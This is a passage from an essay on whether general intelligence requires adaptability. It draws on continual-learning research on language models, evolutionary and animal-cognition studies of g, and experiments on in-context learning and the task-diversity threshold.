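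Will Conner raised an objection closer to the constitutive view. He finds it plausible that a generally intelligent system must be able to transfer knowledge between domains, form new goals in new situations and pursue them adaptively. The commentary replies that intelligence doesn't require autonomy, and gives the example of the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked. The oracle is a good example of intelligence without initiative, but that doesn't settle whether it could learn from its visitors. ARC-AGI-3 has since weakened part of Conner's case, because its players have to work out their goals for themselves.

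Another commenter, David Duffy, compared language models to people with neurological conditions such as Korsakoff's syndrome, in which patients can't recall earlier conversations. He doesn't think such a deficit stops someone from being generally intelligent. H.M.'s case supports this view, at least for short tasks.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google dates general intelligence even earlier, to the first large language models. He argues in Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that they were already general, though barely articulate, because predicting text requires so much knowledge of the world. He and Peter Norvig had earlier based this claim on the models' ability to do things nobody had directly trained them to do. That ability is partly evidence of adaptability, so generality and adaptability are hard to separate even here. Joscha Bach, also quoted in the article, disagrees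 that today's systems are general, because he thinks a truly intelligent one would learn much better from much less.

The clearest test case may be an older kind of model that answers without reasoning first. These models can translate a letter, explain a lease and suggest a recipe. Yet *ARC-AGI-3* notes that in March 2026 they still did poorly on the first ARC puzzles, which take most people about 30 seconds. They can do many familiar kinds of task but are weak at unfamiliar ones. A theorist who counts only familiar tasks can call them general even though they can barely adapt. One who also counts unfamiliar tasks will say that poor adaptability limits their breadth. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) observes that no generally accepted test exists to settle such disputes.

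### Learning that lasts

Researchers on continual learning are trying to build systems that keep learning after their initial training. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting. A network stores many skills in the same parameters, so adjusting those parameters to teach it a new skill can damage the ones it already has.

One solution is to change only a few parameters at a time. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) used a model with a large bank of memory slots and updated only those that a new fact activated unusually strongly. When they taught new facts by adjusting the whole network, the model's score on an older set of general-knowledge questions fell by 89%. With their method, the model learned as many new facts, but the score fell by only 11%. That is a big improvement, but losses of that size would soon add up if they recurred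 each time the model learned something new.

Another solution is to leave the parameters unchanged and let the model keep files. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that plays the ARC-AGI-3 games this way. It tries a few actions, then writes down the rules it has confirmed, the guesses it has ruled out and any scripts it may reuse. The files remain when the model's working text fills up and has to be cleared. The system scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard, running for nine hours on a single graphics processor, with no training on the test games.

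Files are good for storing facts, and scripts can preserve some skills, but other skills are hard to write down. H.M. got better at tracing the star without being able to say what he had learned, and a page of notes on tracing wouldn't have helped a beginner much. A system that relies on notes also has to find the right one when it needs it, which gets harder as the number of notes grows.

For now, developers mostly keep their models up to date by training new ones. Similarly, when Block considered the objection that his machine wouldn't know the latest news, he replied that its programmers could reprogram it from time to time. In that case, only the combination of machine and programmers adapts. In the same way, a company's line of models can adapt over the years even if no single model learns anything lasting.

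A model that nobody updated would lose its breadth only gradually. After twenty years it could still translate French and solve equations, but its advice on tax, medicine and software would be out of date unless its input described what had changed. It would depend entirely on in-context learning to stay useful in those fields, and would have to relearn the same twenty years of changes in every conversation.

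## Whether breadth produces adaptability or the reverse

The claim that adaptability follows from breadth may be about causes as well as definitions. If breadth produces adaptability, breadth should come first, and making a system broader should make it more adaptable. The evidence comes mainly from animal evolution and neural network training.

The variety of problems a system has met is different from the variety it can solve. A courier who has worked in twenty cities may find his way around a new city faster than a courier who has worked in only one. If so, varied experience made him adaptable, and his adaptability lets him work almost anywhere. Most of the evidence that seems to show breadth producing adaptability is about the variety of problems a system has met.

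### Problems that never recur

Many evolutionary psychologists think the mind consists mainly of specialized mechanisms called modules. Each module evolved to deal with one recurring problem, such as recognizing faces, and is of little use for anything else. Chiappe and MacDonald (2003), in *The Evolution of Domain-General Mechanisms in Intelligence and Learning*, argue that modules can't explain everything the mind does, because people and animals also solve problems their ancestors never faced. They think "domain-general" mechanisms, which work on any subject, evolved to solve such problems.

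One of their examples comes from the biologist Bernd Heinrich, who hung meat from a perch on a long string. To reach the meat, a raven has to pull up some string with its beak, hold it down with a foot and repeat this several times. Each movement may be innate, but the sequence is new. Some ravens did this soon after first seeing the string, without gradual trial and error. They didn't pull up the string when it held a rock.

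A general problem-solver could do countless things at any moment, so it needs a way to tell which are worth doing. Chiappe and MacDonald suggest that evolution fixed the goals but not the means of reaching them. A hungry child can cry, copy her brother or work out how to open the cupboard. Whichever she tries, she knows it has worked when she stops being hungry.

An unstable climate may have made flexibility worth having. Ancient pollen shows that wet forest and cold, dry grassland repeatedly replaced each other in Europe over the past million years, at irregular intervals. Some swings between glacial and warm conditions took only decades. The brains of human ancestors grew most when the climate varied most, and species with larger brains tend to live across a wider area. These are only correlations, but they fit a sequence in which varied conditions favoured adaptable animals, which could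 then live in more places.

Critics object that natural selection can't prepare a species for something that never happens twice. A complex trait takes many generations to evolve, so the conditions that favour it have to last or recur. Chiappe and MacDonald try to avoid this objection by redefining an adaptation as an inherited system that helped its owners to reproduce "with sufficient frequency over evolutionary time". Koenigshofer (2017), in *General Intelligence*, replies that "sufficient frequency" still requires recurrence. A trait can help often only if the conditions in which it helps occur often.

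Koenigshofer proposes that every new problem combines new details with an old structure. Lightning may start a bush fire in a different place each time, but fire always destroys what is in its path, and water or earth can always put it out. Natural selection can't store the details, but it can build in a readiness to look for causes, similarities and events that go together. He sees general intelligence as a collection of specialized mechanisms that seem general because nearly every problem involves the relations they deal with.

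The ten-lever machine illustrates what each side gets right. Suppose the lever that gives a reward changes at random from one generation to the next. An animal born to search will do far better on average than one born to pull lever 3, so selection favours searching. But searching works only because there is always a rewarded lever and it stays the same for the animal's whole life. If the rewarded lever changed at random after every pull, the searcher would do no better than the other animal.

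Koenigshofer is right that selection needs something stable to work on, and Chiappe and MacDonald are right that the result can be a way of coping with change. They mostly disagree about whether to call that result an adaptation to novelty. On both accounts, the individual's flexibility explains its breadth. Both also start from a lineage that could already evolve, so one kind of adaptability existed before individuals had either flexibility or breadth.

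### General intelligence in other animals

*The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) reviews the evidence that other animals have general intelligence, here meaning reasoning ability and behavioural flexibility. Most of the studies tested whether animals that do well at one task also do well at others. The factor behind such a pattern within a species is called g, as it is in people, and the review uses G for the equivalent factor in comparisons between species.

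| Animals | What researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mice, in many studies | Usually five or six learning tasks | g typically explains 30% to 40% of the variation, though one study of 60 mice found no g |
| 99 chimpanzees | 13 tasks | A g factor, with a heritability of about 53% |
| 106 chimpanzees | 15 tasks | Two separate factors and no clear g |
| 62 primate species | Published reports of innovation, tool use, social learning, deception and extracting hidden food | G explains 65% of the variation and is higher in species with larger brains |
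| 99 individuals of seven primate species | 17 tasks | No g or G |

Burkart and colleagues think the evidence as a whole favours general intelligence in mice and primates. They suspect some of the negative results are due to small samples. That is plausible, but it makes their conclusion harder to test, because failing to find g in a small sample is then only weak evidence against it.

Correlations can't show which property came first, but a few mouse experiments come closer because the researchers changed what the mice experienced. In one, young mice explored 12 unfamiliar environments. As adults they were more exploratory than other mice, but their g was no higher. In another, researchers gave mice extensive training in working memory, the ability to keep information in mind while using it. This raised g, largely because the mice became better at ignoring distractions.

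The first experiment is some evidence against the idea that varied experience makes an individual a better learner. But twelve environments isn't much variety, and the result isn't evidence about what a varied climate could do to a species over a million years.

Burkart and colleagues also ask why every species didn't evolve general intelligence, given that nearly all would benefit from it. They answer that large brains use a lot of energy and take a long time to grow. Such a brain is more likely to be worth the energy and time if the young can learn from their elders, because they then pick up useful skills more reliably. In a commentary published with the review, Andrew Whiten finds this puzzling, because other researchers often say that the advantage of social learning is that it saves animals from working things out for themselves, which should reduce the need for general intelligence.

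According to the review, learning also comes before a broad set of skills in an individual's life. A chimpanzee that grows up among tool users learns to see a stick as a possible tool without thinking about it. Chimpanzees from groups that don't use tools lack this skill, even though it looks like an inborn module in those that have it. An adult with many such skills has them because it learned them earlier, whether or not it still learns well.

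The influence could also run both ways. According to the "mutualism" theory of human intelligence, abilities that start out separate help one another grow. A child who remembers more words can follow harder explanations, which teach her more words. PsyPost's *reasoning and memory skills build on each other in growing children* describes a study that followed primary-school pupils for several years to test this idea. If the theory is right, it makes little sense to ask whether breadth or adaptability came first in a particular child, because each has contributed to the other since early childhood.

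### What the animal tests measure

These results help show whether breadth or adaptability comes first only if the tests can distinguish the two. In *Domains of generality*, Buskell and Halina (2017) object that the review uses "generality" to mean several things that aren't equivalent: flexible development, a mind not made of modules, reasoning, having something like beliefs, or skills that depend on learning. Each of these may have evolved for a different reason.

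Flexible development is very common. Some bryozoans, tiny animals that live in colonies, grow spines when a predatory sea slug is near. If this kind of flexibility is enough for generality, then generality is ancient and needs no special explanation. Reasoning is much rarer, but it isn't limited to sociable animals. Octopuses solve problems well, yet they often meet other octopuses only to mate, so social learning can hardly explain their intelligence.

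Buskell and Halina also cite experiments on grackles and New Caledonian crows in which behavioural flexibility, or how quickly a bird changed its behaviour when the rules changed, varied independently of problem-solving ability. Flexibility is close to adaptability, and solving many problems is close to breadth, so this is some evidence that adaptability and breadth can vary separately even in animals that have both.

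Van Horik and Lea (2017), in *Disentangling learning from knowing*, raise the more specific problem that fast learning can look like general intelligence. A typical test for birds might measure how quickly they learn which colour hides food, and then how quickly they learn which place does. A bird that forms associations quickly will do well at both, so the common factor would be speed of learning, which they call *a*. They recommend adding tasks that test what an animal knows. The tester would train every animal to the same standard, then give it a single trial with something new and see whether it applies the rule it learned.

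If they are right, much of the animal evidence for generality is evidence of adaptability across a few kinds of task. It then can't show that one produced the other, because the tests measured only adaptability. But some older work on rats suggests otherwise. Chiappe and MacDonald describe a study of five tasks that found a g factor, which explained 34% of the variation and was unrelated to simple learning. Rats that scored well were good at combining things they had learned separately, such as finding a new route when the usual one was blocked.

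The most useful test would be whether animals with a high g are better at applying a solution from one kind of problem to another. Burkart and colleagues list this among the tests that nobody had yet run in rodents or primates. Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, doubt that such research can explain much about evolution. They regard general intelligence as a statistical abstraction rather than a trait that animals have.

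### Training on many tasks

Neural networks are easier to study than animals because researchers can control all the data a network receives and test the network at any point. In the classic experiments, from 2022 and 2023, researchers used networks far smaller than today's language models. They tested when training on a fixed set of tasks produces a network that can learn new tasks from examples in its input.

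Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained a network on handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each sequence contained eight drawings, each followed by a numeric label, and then a ninth for the network to label. Each character kept the same label throughout training. In many of the sequences, called "bursty", three of the first eight drawings showed the same character as the ninth. The network could label the ninth drawing in these sequences either by using what it had learned earlier in training or by finding the label earlier in the sequence.

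The researchers then tested these two methods separately. In one test they used two characters the network had never seen and labelled them 0 and 1 at random, so only looking back could help. In the other, the ninth character was familiar but hadn't appeared among the first eight, so only memory could help.

Increasing the number of characters in training from 100 to 1,600 made the networks better at looking back at examples in their input and worse at remembering labels from training. Rotating and flipping the drawings raised the number of characters to 12,800 and strengthened both effects. A plausible explanation is that a hundred labels are easy to memorize, and once a network has memorized them, it gains little from looking back.

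Besides variety, the training had to include bursty sequences, since looking back is useless if the answer never appears earlier in the sequence. Transformers, the type of network behind large language models, learned to look back, but recurrent networks of the same size, an older type, did not. Chan and colleagues also got one transformer to both memorize and look back well by making a few characters very common and most of them rare, much as a few words make up most of everyday English. The network memorized the common characters and looked back for new ones.

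### The diversity threshold

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, measured how much variety it takes. Their task is like working out prices from grocery bills. A shop sells eight kinds of fruit at unknown prices, and each example gives the quantities in one basket and the total bill, with a small random error. After each basket, up to a maximum of 16, the network predicts the next bill. In symbols,

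y = w · x + ε

where x is the list of quantities, w the list of prices, y the bill and ε the error. (The experiment also allowed negative quantities and prices.) Each price list counts as one task. The researchers trained networks on M different price lists and then tested them on new ones.

There are two ideal strategies to compare a network with. The first is to recall the M price lists from training and take an average of them, giving more weight to those that fit the bills so far:

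ŵ = Σ pᵢwᵢ, with pᵢ proportional to exp(−Eᵢ/2σ²)

Here ŵ is the estimated price list, wᵢ is the i-th list from training, Eᵢ is the total of its squared errors on the bills so far, and σ² is the variance of the random error, which was 0.25. The second strategy ignores the training lists and calculates prices directly from the bills, by a standard method called ridge regression:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

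where X contains all the baskets so far, y all the bills, and I is the identity matrix.

Suppose the shops sell only apples, and the training shops charged either £1 or £3 per apple. A new shop charges £5, so a bill for two apples is £10. The first strategy estimates £3 per apple, the closest price from training, and more bills will never raise that estimate. The second estimates 20/4.25, or about £4.71. After ten such bills, its estimate is 200/40.25, or about £4.97.

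With up to about 64 price lists in training, the networks behaved like the first strategy. They predicted bills almost perfectly for shops in the training data and badly for new ones. With more lists, they gradually came to resemble the second strategy and could also predict bills for new shops.

The threshold appeared when the researchers gave the networks more practice on the same price lists. With fewer than about 16,000 lists, extra practice generally moved a network towards recall. With more than about 33,000, it moved the network towards calculating, which made it better at new tasks. This is surprising because every training task used a list the network had seen thousands of times, and perfect recall would have given a better training score.

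In some networks, a form of adaptability came first during training, and success based on memory then partly replaced it. A smaller network with a lower threshold, trained on too few lists, first moved towards the general method and then turned towards recall. With more lists, this turn came later, and quadrupling their number nearly doubled the time before it. Chan and colleagues also saw some networks lose part of their ability to look back as they memorized more labels.

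Later work has supported the threshold. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) found that it also occurs when the training tasks have a structure, as when the prices of apples and pears tend to rise together, and that it doesn't depend on which tasks the researchers use for testing. An earlier mathematical analysis of a simplified network had put the threshold at the point where the number of training tasks equals the number of unknowns in each task, which would be only eight price lists for eight kinds of fruit. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the analysis applies to very large problems, but they suggest that the level of the threshold depends heavily on the network and how it is trained.

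These experiments are good evidence that variety in training can cause adaptability, but weaker evidence that breadth of ability does. A network past the threshold can work out the prices in almost any shop, but it can't do anything else, so it is adaptable without being general. Raventós and colleagues also point out that it isn't clear how to divide ordinary text into tasks and count them, which makes it hard to say whether a language model has passed any such threshold.

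### The learning that came before

Training is a kind of adaptation, because it changes a network that does nothing well until it makes fewer errors. So the first adaptable thing in these experiments was the network together with its training procedure. The finished network's ability to learn from examples and its success in new shops came later.

This seems to favour the constitutive view, because adaptation came before breadth in both the animals and the networks. A defender of that view could say that nothing has ever become general without adapting.

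That may well be true of a system's past, but a system that adapted once can't necessarily adapt now. System B, for example, kept its skills when the engineer removed its ability to learn.

Untrained networks and bacteria can adapt without having broad abilities, so adaptability doesn't come only from breadth. The evidence also suggests that broad systems rarely arise without adaptation somewhere in their past. Filling a computer's memory at random could in principle produce a superb translator, but the odds are negligible.

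### Causes and meanings

Even if people had developed broad abilities long before they became adaptable, adaptability could still be part of what "general intelligence" means, because a definition can include things that happen at different times. For example, a woman is a widow only if she married and her husband later died, and both events are part of what "widow" means.

A cause of something also isn't necessarily part of its definition. Sunburn has to come from the sun, so an identical burn from a lamp isn't sunburn. A tan usually comes from the sun too, but many people would still call it a tan if it came from a sunbed. No study of skin could explain why we treat the two words differently. Likewise, evidence that learning produces breadth doesn't show whether general intelligence has to come from learning, as sunburn has to come from the sun, or only usually does, like a tan.

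Evidence about causes can still show which version of the consequence view is plausible. On one version, a system becomes broad first, and its breadth makes it adaptable. Little of the evidence from animals or networks supports that, although the mutualism theory allows for some influence in that direction. Legg and Hutter's version doesn't require breadth to cause adaptability. On their version, we can infer adaptability from breadth, just as we can infer that a house has a boiler if it stays warm all winter, even though the boiler produces the warmth.
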